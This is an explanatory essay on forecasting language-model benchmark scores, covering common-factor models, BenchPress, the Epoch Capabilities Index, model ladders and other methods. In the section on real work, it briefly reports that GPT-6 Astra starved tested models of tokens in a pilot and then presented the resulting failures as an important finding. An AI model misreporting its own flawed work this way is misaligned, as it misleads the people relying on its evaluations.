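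Fitting the average directly can therefore explain an error smaller than 1.5 points, but probably not an error as small as 0.02. Given the number of items in each of the 17 tests, the standard error of the average is at most about 0.7 points if items are independent, and the 32 items of Novel Concepts account for more than half of that variance. The standard error that matters for the prediction is probably lower, because all the models answered the same items, so an unusually hard set would also have lowered the scores used to fit the curve. Still, it is hard to imagine a method that could reliably predict the average to within 0.02 points, and much of that precision was probably luck.

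The forecast for the 1.4-billion-parameter model with the longest training missed by about 1.8 points, close to what the formula gives for unrelated errors. But forecasts made without the shorter-trained model of that size missed by about 5 points on RedPajama and 7 on RefinedWeb, well above the 3.0 points that the formula gives for a correlation of 0.2. The formula describes how tasks scatter around a correct trend. Averaging more tasks reduces that scatter, but it does not correct a curve that bends the wrong way beyond the models used to fit it.

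## How much does a model's overall score say about one task?

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a model's average score gives some information about its score on every task, though it does not determine any of them. Researchers usually measure how much information it gives by assuming a common factor, an unobserved overall ability inferred from how scores on many tasks rise and fall together.

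### One ability and many tasks

In the simplest version, a model's score p on a task satisfies

log(p/(1 − p)) = a(θ − d) + u

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. θ is the model's overall ability, which is the same for every task. The task has a difficulty d and a slope a, which sets how strongly ability affects the score. The last term, u, is specific to one model on one task. A model trained on unusually many legal documents would have a positive u on a law test. If u is zero, p follows an S-shaped curve as θ rises and passes through 50% where θ equals d. Other versions replace θ with two or three abilities, each with its own slope.

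Suppose models A and B have the same θ. If u were zero, both would score 50% on a programming test and a law test, because their ability equals the difficulty of those tests, and 95% on an easier school science test. Now let A's u be +1 in programming and −1 in law, and B's be −1 in programming and +1 in law. In science, u is zero for both.

| Task | Score implied by θ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
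| Programming | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| Law | 50% | 27% | 73% |
| School science | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Someone who knew only θ would mispredict four of the six scores by 23 points. The same u changes a score less when the score is near 100%. For example, a u of −1 in science would lower a score of 95% only to 87%.

How well θ predicts performance on one task also depends on which models are being compared. Suppose u has a standard deviation of 1 across models, and a(θ − d) has a standard deviation of 2. Overall ability then accounts for 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the variance in log-odds on that task. The leading models are much closer in ability. If a(θ − d) has a standard deviation of only 0.5 among them, and u still has a standard deviation of 1, the share falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 20%, even though the task is the same. A study of models of all sizes can therefore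 find a very strong common factor even when overall ability is a weak predictor of which of the two best models is better at a given task.

### Three components in eight benchmarks

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for common abilities in about 100 public models. Their main analysis covers 77 base models (pretrained but not further trained to follow instructions) from 21 families. They applied principal component analysis to the models' scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.

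The first component, roughly a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. The second component emphasizes mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming.

The top three of eight components must account for at least 37.5% of the variance even if the benchmarks have nothing in common, so the 97% is less striking than it sounds. The 80% is stronger evidence that the benchmarks overlap, since the minimum for one component is 12.5%. Ruan and colleagues cite a similar result from Ilić, in which a single factor explained 85% of performance on two public leaderboards.

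Ruan and colleagues then used the components in place of compute, which is a poor way to compare models trained with different recipes. Within most families, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but each family had its own line. Once a model's components are known, its compute no longer matters for predicting its score on another task, and a single S-shaped curve can relate the components to that score for every family.

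Combining model families puts more points on the curve. A single family usually has three to five models, often with wide gaps between sizes, as GPT-3 had. Dozens of models from many families fill in much of those gaps. On several tasks that other researchers had called emergent, Ruan and colleagues found that scores followed a smooth S-curve. Curves fitted only to models weaker than Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 accurately predicted the stronger models' scores. For those tasks, Wei and colleagues were wrong to conclude that smaller models' performance could not predict the ability.

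The same method predicted how well GPT-4 would act as an agent, carrying out tasks over several steps, from a curve fitted to models weaker than GPT-3.5. Programming ability contributed most to the prediction. The curve estimates a model's agent score from its scores on standard tests, so nobody could have made this prediction before GPT-4 existed, because it required GPT-4's own test scores.

### Predicting a recorded result from model, size and task

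A forecaster with no test scores for a model may still know its family and number of parameters. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) tested how well such details predict scores, using 56,143 results from BIG-bench. The results cover 51 models from six families on 313 tasks, with zero to five solved examples in the input. They trained a small neural network on most of the results to predict a score from the model's family, its size, the task and the number of examples.

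On randomly chosen records held out of training, the network explained more than 95% of the variance, with a typical error below 5 percentage points. This was a fairly easy test because the training data could include the same model's scores on the same task with one solved example and with three, and the score with two is usually close to those.

Ye and colleagues therefore also hid every result of certain model families on certain tasks, whatever the model's size and the number of examples. The network could still learn from those families' results on other tasks and from other families' results on those tasks. The explained variance fell from 95% to 86%, so the unexplained share nearly tripled, from 5% to 14%. If the hidden scores were as widely spread as before, the typical error grew from 5 points to more than 8.

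Explained variance also makes predictions look better when it is calculated across many tasks at once, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points for average scores across tasks, but only 5 points for models' scores within any one task. Predicting each task's average for every model would then explain 400/425, or 94%, of the variance without distinguishing any model from another. Ye and colleagues' network had learned more than this, since it did much better than a baseline that added an effect for the model to an effect for the task.

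Tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent were only slightly harder to predict than the rest, with 94% of the variance explained, compared with 95%. Some versions of modified arithmetic, a task known for abrupt jumps, were among the five most predictable tasks. Ye and colleagues suggest that the network's training data included the same jump in other models, or in the same model with a different number of examples in the prompt. It is much easier to predict a jump that other models have already made than to predict the first one.

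The network's predictions were less accurate for larger models, and this trend was clearest when the researchers trained the network on the same number of records from each size group. They had also removed tasks on which every model scored zero. Those tasks would have been trivial to predict in 2023, but a later model might do unexpectedly well on them.

### Filling in a table of current models

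Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, applied the idea to much newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks as of May 2026. Developers test their models on different benchmarks, so only 2,604 of the 11,172 model-benchmark pairs had a score. Their method, BenchPress, estimates the missing scores.

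BenchPress first converts percentage scores to log-odds and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. The estimate for a missing score is then

overall mean + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The offsets show how far the model and the benchmark lie above or below the mean. The two products adjust for particular strengths. Each model has its own u₁ and u₂, each benchmark has its own v₁ and v₂, and the method fits them all to the known scores. In a separate test of how many factors to use, two factors gave the smallest error on hidden scores, and adding more made the predictions worse.

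When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 percentage points. Part of that error is unavoidable, because running the same test twice can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and different testing software can change it by more than 5. But a few of the misses were very large, and the study reports medians because those misses would dominate the mean.

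Five known scores per model were enough for most of this accuracy. When these came from five benchmarks including graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), competitive programming (Codeforces) and abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-1), the median error on the other benchmarks was 3.93 points. The researchers chose those five because they worked well on this table, so the figure probably understates the error somewhat. In a stricter test, they predicted scores for 27 newly released models, using only five of each model's own scores and data from before its release. The median error was 4.83 points, only slightly higher than for the older models.

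Zeng and Papailiopoulos also examined parts of the table with no gaps, where two components explained over 90% of the variance. This is weaker evidence that two factors suffice than the accuracy on hidden scores, because these parts were small. The one with the most benchmarks had 13, but only six models. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so two components would have explained at least 40% of the variance whatever the scores were.

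Some benchmarks are much less closely tied to general ability than others. The weakest links were with OmniDocBench (reading complex documents), FACTS Grounding (keeping answers to a supplied text), a safety test, MathArena Apex (very hard competition problems) and MRCR (recall from long inputs). A benchmark with a weak link can sometimes still be predicted well. MRCR, for example, depends strongly on the second factor, which separates long inputs and programming from web search and competition mathematics. Predictions were least reliable where few models had been tested on a benchmark or the table contained nothing similar to it, both of which are true of any new kind of test, and where the data came from much older models.

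BenchPress also preserved 92.1% of the rankings between pairs of models on the same benchmark, ignoring true differences of up to five points. But a user choosing between the leading models may care most about differences that small.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

If one ability explains most of the variation, it makes sense to summarize a model by its estimate of that ability. Epoch AI does this in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α is

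1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the common-factor formula without u, so any strength or weakness a model has on one particular benchmark counts as noise around the curve.

Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from all the recorded scores. The index takes benchmark difficulty into account, whereas a plain average would penalize a model tested only on hard benchmarks. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after normalization. Epoch fixes the index's arbitrary units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and reports a range of plausible values for every other model.

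Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same gain in overall ability therefore raises the score a little on one benchmark and a lot on the other, even though neither the model nor the test is irregular.

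### A missing score and a future one

We can use the table to estimate an existing model's missing score. If a model has an ECI of 150 but has not been tested on ARC-AGI, the best guess from the table is 72%. A method such as BenchPress can improve on this by using the model's other scores to estimate which kinds of task it is especially good at.

For a model that no one has trained yet, the forecaster must first predict its ECI. Suppose the forecaster predicts an ECI 5 points too low and so expects the model to score 50% on some benchmark. The model would actually score 60% if the benchmark had WeirdML's slope, and 74% if it had ARC-AGI's. Past trends have underpredicted the index before. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 in November, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Ruan and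 colleagues' lines relating compute to ability could supply the estimate for the next model in a family, if its developer keeps the same recipe. The forecaster still wouldn't know the model's particular strengths, because it has no other scores from which to infer them.

A forecast can also fail because the task's slope and difficulty are unknown. For example, the best model so far on a new benchmark might have an ECI of 150 and score 1%, while all weaker models score practically zero. A 1% score at that ECI fits a slope of 0.21 and a difficulty of about 172, but it also fits a slope of 0.08 and a difficulty of about 207. At an ECI of 174, the expected score is 61% in the first case and 6% in the second. Both are consistent with the common-factor model, and only scores from models further up the curve, or from a very similar task, could distinguish them.

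Ganguli and colleagues were concerned with what a developer can know before training a larger model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos show that a few cheap tests can replace many expensive ones after training. The success of filling in missing scores is therefore little evidence for or against Ganguli and colleagues' thesis.

### Which tasks count, and how much

An overall score also depends on which tasks go into it. Epoch AI gives more weight to benchmarks that carry more signal about general ability, and the formula shows roughly how much more. If a model is expected to score p on a benchmark, one extra point of capability raises the score by αp(1 − p). Epoch assumes that the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 2σ√(p(1 − p)), where σ is specific to the benchmark. A benchmark's weight is approximately the square of the ratio between the two, which is proportional to

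α²p(1 − p)/σ²

If a model scores about 50% on both ARC-AGI and WeirdML and the two are equally noisy, ARC-AGI has about seven times the weight of WeirdML because its slope is 2.6 times as steep. A benchmark on which the model is expected to score 95% has about a fifth of the weight it would have at 50%. This weighting is a reasonable way to estimate one shared ability precisely, but it does not account for how much anyone needs the skill that a benchmark tests.

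Epoch AI chooses the benchmarks before the formula weights them. According to its *FAQ*, it looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy, and adds older ones to cover a wider range of difficulty. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* lists GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU among the older tests. The *FAQ* warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI even if it is very good in its field, and that the index may overestimate models optimized for certain benchmarks.

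Which of two models ranks higher on an index can depend on how many tests the index includes from each subject. Suppose model A performs at a level of 154 on mathematics benchmarks and 146 on software benchmarks, and model B does the reverse. If all benchmarks are equally informative, an index with three mathematics tests and one software test puts A ahead by about 152 to 148. With one mathematics test and three software tests, B leads by the same margin.

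Something similar happened with two leading models of 2026. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. On the software engineering part of the index, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. GPT-6 Astra leads overall partly because of mathematics, where it scored a record 170. Its overall lead of 2 points is also no larger than the difference between two published figures for Fable 5.1. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166, still behind GPT-6 Astra. Epoch fits all the results together, so adding results for other models can shift a model's estimate.

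### The index and real work

Epoch has also tested models on its own employees' work, which is a direct way to check how well the index predicts performance on tasks outside it. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared six models. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the ECI.

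For an earlier round, held in October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) measured what share of an employee's requirements each model's work met on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each.

This tie agrees with the index, where the two models were also close, but it is a rough measurement. The October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, its average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 7.5 points, so the round could easily have missed a true difference of 10 points. That difference would correspond to about 2 ECI points if scores on the work tasks rose with the index as steeply as ARC-AGI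 scores do, and about 6 if they rose as steeply as WeirdML scores.

A forecaster also could not have derived the 65% figure from a model's ECI alone. To convert an ECI into an expected score, the forecaster needs the difficulty and slope of the work tasks, which can be estimated only from scores on those tasks or very similar ones.

The type of task may explain why models that lead the index still fell short of Epoch's standard. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on open-ended ones that call for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Most benchmarks use problems with easily graded answers, so an index built from them may contain little information about such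 judgement.

The average score on Epoch's work tasks depends on which tasks are included. Before the October round, the researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Adding back one task with a score of 100% to 11 tasks that average 65% would raise the average to 68%. The choice of tasks can also change how models rank. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from 11 fields in which they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite poor results in software engineering, so another model could have come first if the set had included more software tasks.

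## Can better methods forecast single tasks?

An index such as Epoch's is calculated from test scores, and a model has none before it is trained. Its developer can only work from smaller models or, once training has begun, from the new model's early results. Several research groups have used this information to forecast single tasks, and some of their errors are far smaller than Gadre and colleagues'.

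### A ladder of small models

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained a "ladder" of 16 small models to forecast the performance of two OLMo 2 models. The two targets have 7 and 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 4 and 5 trillion tokens. The small models came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the four models of each size were trained on about 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The ladder and its targets shared a basic design and a mixture of training data. Training the ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ operations, or 3.2% of the smaller target's compute, 1.3% of the larger one's and just under 1% of the two combined.

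This is a two-step forecast like Gadre and colleagues', but with a different loss in the middle. Bhagia and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers to the task's own questions, divided by the length of each answer in bytes. They forecast this task loss with

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each task has its own values for the other constants. An S-shaped curve then converts task loss into accuracy. For MMLU it is

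Accuracy = 1 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

When L is very high, this gives 26%, about the chance level, and accuracy rises as L falls. Bhagia and colleagues fitted each curve to about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder's training runs, whereas Gadre and colleagues fitted their three constants to only six models. The table gives the error of the complete forecast in percentage points.

| Task | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
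|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| SIQA | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBook QA | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The forecasts for the first four tasks are impressive because the target models took about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder. By the fitted constants, that run would have scored roughly 40% on MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter model scored about 49%, so a forecast of no improvement would have missed by about 9 points, while the actual forecast missed by 0.6. On HellaSwag, the same model got about 18% of items wrong, and the forecast missed by 1.2 points, or about 7% of that error rate. Gadre and colleagues' forecasts for HellaSwag missed by 26% to 82% of the error rate.

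The forecast for ARC Challenge was much less accurate. The largest ladder run would have scored roughly 42%, and the forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model was about 51%, but the model scored over 61%. The forecast predicted only about half of the improvement. With 1,172 items, the test has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so sampling error cannot explain the miss. The first step overestimated the loss and the second underestimated the accuracy, so the errors added up.

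When Bhagia and colleagues used loss on C4 text as the intermediate measure instead of task loss, the prediction error on ARC Challenge fell from 10.4 points to 0.9, but the error on HellaSwag rose from 1.2 to 3.7. C4 loss had the lower average error on both target models. They still recommend task loss, partly because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most items, and partly because C4 loss may not be a good predictor for tasks in unusual domains. Forecasters cannot know which measure will work better for a particular task before they train the target model.

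All these results come from testers comparing the probabilities a model gives to the full text of each answer. Many testers instead list the options in the input and ask for a letter. Small models guess at random in that format, so the ladder gives no information about how larger models will do in it. Both target models learned to answer by letter quite suddenly and on every task at once, the smaller after about 70,000 training steps and the larger after about 20,000. Bhagia and colleagues predicted MMLU accuracy in this format to within 0.4 points by fitting the accuracy curve to checkpoints from after the jump. But they used checkpoints from up to halfway through the smaller target's training and a quarter of the way through the larger one's, so this forecast could not have been made before training.

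### Noise as a warning sign

Noise in the task loss may help show beforehand which of these predictions to trust. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss varied across the last ten checkpoints of the ladder's largest and longest run. A model's ability should hardly change over so short a stretch, so most of this variation is noise. Across ten tasks, including two that the researchers had left out of the main results because they were noisy, the noise had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step for the 7-billion-parameter model.

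That figure depends heavily on Winogrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, which had both the noisiest loss and by far the largest second-step error. Across the other nine tasks, the correlation is about 0.3. The correlation between noise and the error of the complete forecast is also about 0.3 with Winogrande included.

The four tasks with the steadiest loss were HellaSwag, PIQA, SIQA and MMLU, and each had a relative error of 2% or less. Among the six noisier tasks, errors ranged from 1.8% on BoolQ to 16.9% on ARC Challenge. On this evidence, steady loss probably means that a task can be forecast accurately, but noisy loss doesn't necessarily mean that it can't.

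When the ladder used only 0.1% of the smaller target model's compute instead of 3.2%, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder generally improved the forecasts more than training small ones for longer.

### A direct formula

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple predict benchmark scores directly from compute, without predicting the loss first. Their formula, −log Q = A/C^α, relates the chance-corrected score Q to compute C, with only two constants per benchmark. They tested the approach on 12 benchmarks with 130 training runs. For some multiple-choice benchmarks, they estimated the chance level by training ten tiny models and averaging their scores. On ARC-Easy this gave 29%, slightly more than guessing would.

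GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems, shows how a prediction works. The published constants come to α = 0.373 and A = 1.23 × 10⁸ if the paper's table lists e^(−α) and log A, the reading that gives sensible scores. At 6 × 10²¹ operations, A/C^α is 0.943, so Q is e^(−0.943), or 39%. The largest run used 3.77 × 10²² operations, 6.3 times as many. This multiplies A/C^α by 6.3^(−0.373), or about 0.50, reducing it to 0.475, so the predicted score is e^(−0.475), or 62%.

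The chance level on GSM8K is zero, so 62% is also the raw score. On ARC Challenge, where the estimated chance level is 21.5%, the same procedure gives a Q of 44% for the largest run. The raw score is then 21.5% plus 44% of the remaining 78.5%, or 56%. These constants come from a fit to all the runs, including the largest, so the calculations illustrate the formula but do not test it.

To test the formula's forecasts, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the larger ones. The predictions missed by 2.0 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. A forecast of no progress beyond the fitted range would have missed the largest model's GSM8K score by about 23 points, so even the worst of the 12 forecasts was useful. The more flexible formula, which includes a bend, did slightly worse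 on average but better on six of the 12 benchmarks. The simple formula is therefore a sensible default, though not the best choice for every task.

The formula also assumes that a model with enough compute would get everything right, which is impossible if the test's answer key contains errors. Krajewski and colleagues added a constant to let the score level off below 100%. On HellaSwag, the estimated ceiling was 91% and the forecast error fell from 3.0 points to 0.8. On WebQS, a set of factual questions, the error also fell, but the estimated ceiling was 51%, which is unlikely to be the real limit. On GSM8K, the error grew from 5.6 points to 6.4. The extra constant helps when models' scores are close enough to the ceiling to show where it is.

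Two extensions cover choices that developers often make. The first replaces compute with separate terms for parameters and training tokens, so it can describe models trained for an unusually long time. Its predictions for held-out runs were off by 1.8 points on average. The second predicts the chance of solving a problem from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, at least once in several attempts. Its predictions were off by 2.8 points.

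Every task needs a minimum scale before the formula works. For most benchmarks, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores varied too much. By the constants above, a model needs about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations to reach 5% on GSM8K, whereas the formula gives 10 points above chance on ARC-Easy at 3 × 10¹⁸, the smallest budget in the fit. A forecaster whose largest run used 10²⁰ operations could forecast ARC-Easy but would have no runs to fit for GSM8K. Even runs above the cut-off may not be enough for a reliable forecast. In a separate analysis, relative error fell below 10% only beyond a threshold that differed from task to task.

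The results cover only one modern training recipe and only models with no further training after pretraining. Krajewski and colleagues do not give prediction intervals, so a developer cannot tell from the formula whether a forecast of 62% implies a likely range of 60–64% or 50–74%.

### One step or two?

Krajewski and colleagues found that two-step methods missed by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. They attribute the gap to compounding errors. The published averages for the direct formula match its results when only five of the 12 benchmarks are counted, all multiple-choice, so the comparison probably doesn't cover mathematics or programming.

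Bhagia and colleagues showed how errors can compound when they tried an intermediate measure that takes the wrong options into account. On PIQA, a value of 0.69 corresponded to guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%. Because this range is so narrow, an error of 0.6% in the first step became an error of 2.9% in the final score. On MMLU, forecasts using this measure missed by 9 to 10 points, while forecasts using only the correct answers missed by less than one point.

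But Bhagia and colleagues also tried a direct forecast, and its average error was more than 30 points, much worse than that of their two-step forecast. Their direct method had little in common with that of Krajewski and colleagues, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Bhagia and colleagues fitted a formula with seven constants to the 16 final results of their ladder, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted formula predicted the same score for every model size. Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants to dozens of runs. The number of constants per data point probably affects accuracy more than the number of steps does.

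How far each study extrapolated may also matter. Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated over a factor of less than seven in compute, and Bhagia and colleagues over factors of 80 and 200. No one has shown that the direct formula would stay within 2 points over a range that long.

### Items of unequal difficulty

A benchmark's score is an average over items, and items of different difficulty improve at different scales. Suppose half the items in a test are easy and half are hard. Suppose also that each half follows Krajewski and colleagues' formula exactly, and that the right-hand side halves for every tenfold increase in compute.

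| Compute | Easy half | Hard half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.03% | 22% |
| 10 | 67% | 2% | 34% |
| 100 | 82% | 14% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 64% |

The whole test does not follow the formula, even though both halves do. Someone who fitted the formula to the first two whole-test scores would predict 47% at the next step, which is nearly right. They would predict 58% at the last step, which is 6 points too low, because the hard half begins to contribute only after the first two scores.

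Grouping the items by difficulty and forecasting each group separately would avoid this error in principle. Krajewski and colleagues suggest dividing tests by difficulty to find out when a forecast should work, but they leave this to future research. If the invented test were of ordinary length, the smallest model would score zero on its hard half. Grouping would show which part of the score is based on evidence, but it would not provide evidence about the rest. It can also mislead, because an item that small models got right by luck will be placed in the easy group and later seem to have become harder.

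OpenAI's 2023 forecast for GPT-4 covered only part of HumanEval. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller runs, which used up to 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and extrapolated the mean logarithm of the pass rate. A problem's pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

The hardest problems affect this mean far more than they affect an ordinary score. For example, four problems with pass rates of 80%, 40%, 10% and 1% have an ordinary average of 33%, but their mean logarithm is −2.01, which corresponds to a pass rate of 13%. If the hardest problem's pass rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the ordinary average rises by only a quarter of a point, while the mean logarithm rises by 0.17, as much as if any other pass rate had doubled. If a model never solves a problem, the logarithm is minus infinity, so such a forecast has to leave out problems that the small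 models never solve, even though a new ability would be most surprising on those problems.

The forecast was also of little use for predicting performance on any one problem. OpenAI noted that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale even where the overall trend was smooth.

### Forecasting the rest of a run

All the methods so far assume that scores follow a curve of a particular shape. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the formula with a small neural network, NeuNeu, that learns from many earlier training runs how scores tend to develop. NeuNeu receives a model's past scores on a task, the amount of compute between them, and the probabilities the model currently gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It then predicts the score at a later point in the same run.

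NeuNeu was trained on 144 public runs from the DataDecide collection, covering six model sizes and 24 training sets. It was tested on runs with a new random seed, runs on C4 (which was not in its training material), and models from other families with up to 12 billion parameters. Given the first 20% of each run, it predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 points over 66 tasks. S-shaped curves that predict score from loss had an error of 3.56 points, even though they were given the true loss at the point being predicted.

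The 66 tasks are less varied than they seem. The paper's results for individual tasks reproduce both averages if 57 of the tasks are MMLU subjects, on which small models score close to chance. By the same calculation, always guessing a task's average score in the training runs would miss by only about 4.1 points. NeuNeu misses by about half that, which is a real gain but less striking when scores vary so little.

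The same caution applies to NeuNeu's success on unseen tasks. When the researchers withheld 13 randomly chosen tasks from its training, its error on them did not rise. But about 11 of the 13 were probably MMLU subjects, and NeuNeu had trained on most of the other MMLU subjects.

About 90% of the improvement over the S-shaped curves came from using a flexible network with the history of scores, and 10% came from the token probabilities. Replacing those probabilities with their average gave no benefit over the history alone. So token probabilities contain some information about single tasks that an average loss does not, but a model's past scores contain much more.

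Unlike a fitted formula, NeuNeu also produces an uncertainty range for its predictions. The range should contain the true score 80% of the time, and it did so 77.6% of the time. NeuNeu correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the better score on a task in 76.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curves.

A developer can use this method only after completing a fifth of the training run, whereas the ladder used a few percent of the compute needed to train either target model. The forecast is also easier because it covers a factor of five in compute within one run. By that point, the model's results already reflect its size, data and random seed, whose effects a developer forecasting from smaller models has to assume. The experiments cover only tasks with a fixed set of answers, so they do not show how well the method would forecast written solutions or working programs.

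### Reading an expert's solution

The problem of minimum scale is most severe on hard reasoning tests, because small models may all score near zero. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) look for a signal that appears earlier. They give a model a worked solution and measure how well it predicts each token. A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps in the worked solution.

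Patel and colleagues use solutions written by three strong language models, the "experts", and keep both right and wrong solutions. They calculate ten quantities from each solution, such as how often the expert's next token is the top choice of the model being tested, and how uncertain that model is. They average each quantity in eight ways, for example with more weight on rare words, which gives 80 proxy measures. They then fit a simple statistical model to find the combination of measures that best matches the ranking of models on tests with known results.

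They tested this on 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, using six tests of competition mathematics, programming, science and professional knowledge. The method learned from four tests and ranked the models on the other two. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on ordinary web text. That roughly means the method put about four in five pairs of models in the right order, and loss about three in five. The method had already learned from a random 60% of the models, so only the two tests were entirely new to it.

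No single measure was enough. The best one chosen without knowledge of the target test reached 0.54, while a combination of three reached 0.78. Ranking models is also easier than forecasting their scores. A developer may learn that one model will beat another at olympiad problems, but not whether either will solve 5% or 50% of them.

Patel and colleagues did forecast scores in a separate experiment, by tracking the proxies through a training run. They extrapolated accuracy over an 18-fold range of compute, more than three times the range NeuNeu covered, with about half the error of existing methods. However, their method also requires the early part of the run.

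### Scores after further training

Most of these forecasts stop at the end of pretraining, although developers release models only after further training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use scores from thousands of public models to estimate the score a finished model can attain with a given amount of pretraining compute. They define the attainable score as the one that only 2% of finished models built with that much compute exceed, and describe it with an S-shaped curve for each of six tests. At 10²⁴ operations, the curves give 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and 54% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark.

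Zhang and colleagues fitted the curves to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. A curve that was far too high would also have passed this check, because the share cannot exceed 100%. On a second measure, which penalizes curves for being too high, the S-shaped curve had an error about a fifth lower than a flat line that ignores compute.

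In mathematics, the score attainable with a fixed amount of compute kept rising from one period to the next, so the old curve soon predicted scores that were too low. The check covered only amounts of compute common to both periods, so it shows how well a curve predicts scores under new training methods, but not whether it holds for larger models.

A developer might still find it easier to plan with the best score a model can attain after further training than with the pretrained model's score. Pretrained models that used more compute quite often scored lower than those that used less, while the best scores after further training rose much more consistently with compute.

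### How hard will a new task be?

A forecaster may also face a test that no model has taken. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) try to predict how hard a single task, such as fixing a bug or filling in a form on a website, will be for AI agents. They do this from the task's description, before any agent attempts it. They collected results for 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and used a simple version of the common-factor formula to estimate each task's difficulty, based on which agents had succeeded at it.

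Their method uses language models to reason about the assignment without attempting it. One model writes out its reasoning, and others measure how predictable each word of that reasoning is. A statistical model combines these measurements with features such as the length and structure of the assignment's description. This uses about a twenty-fifth of the tokens needed for ten real attempts at each assignment.

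When the method had learned from other assignments in the same benchmarks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.40. On a benchmark it had never seen, the correlation was 0.23, compared with 0.10 when using only the length of the description. A rank correlation of 0.23 means correctly picking the harder of two assignments about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Such predictions may help someone adding items to an existing test, but they are far too weak for a developer to know whether the next model will pass a new one.

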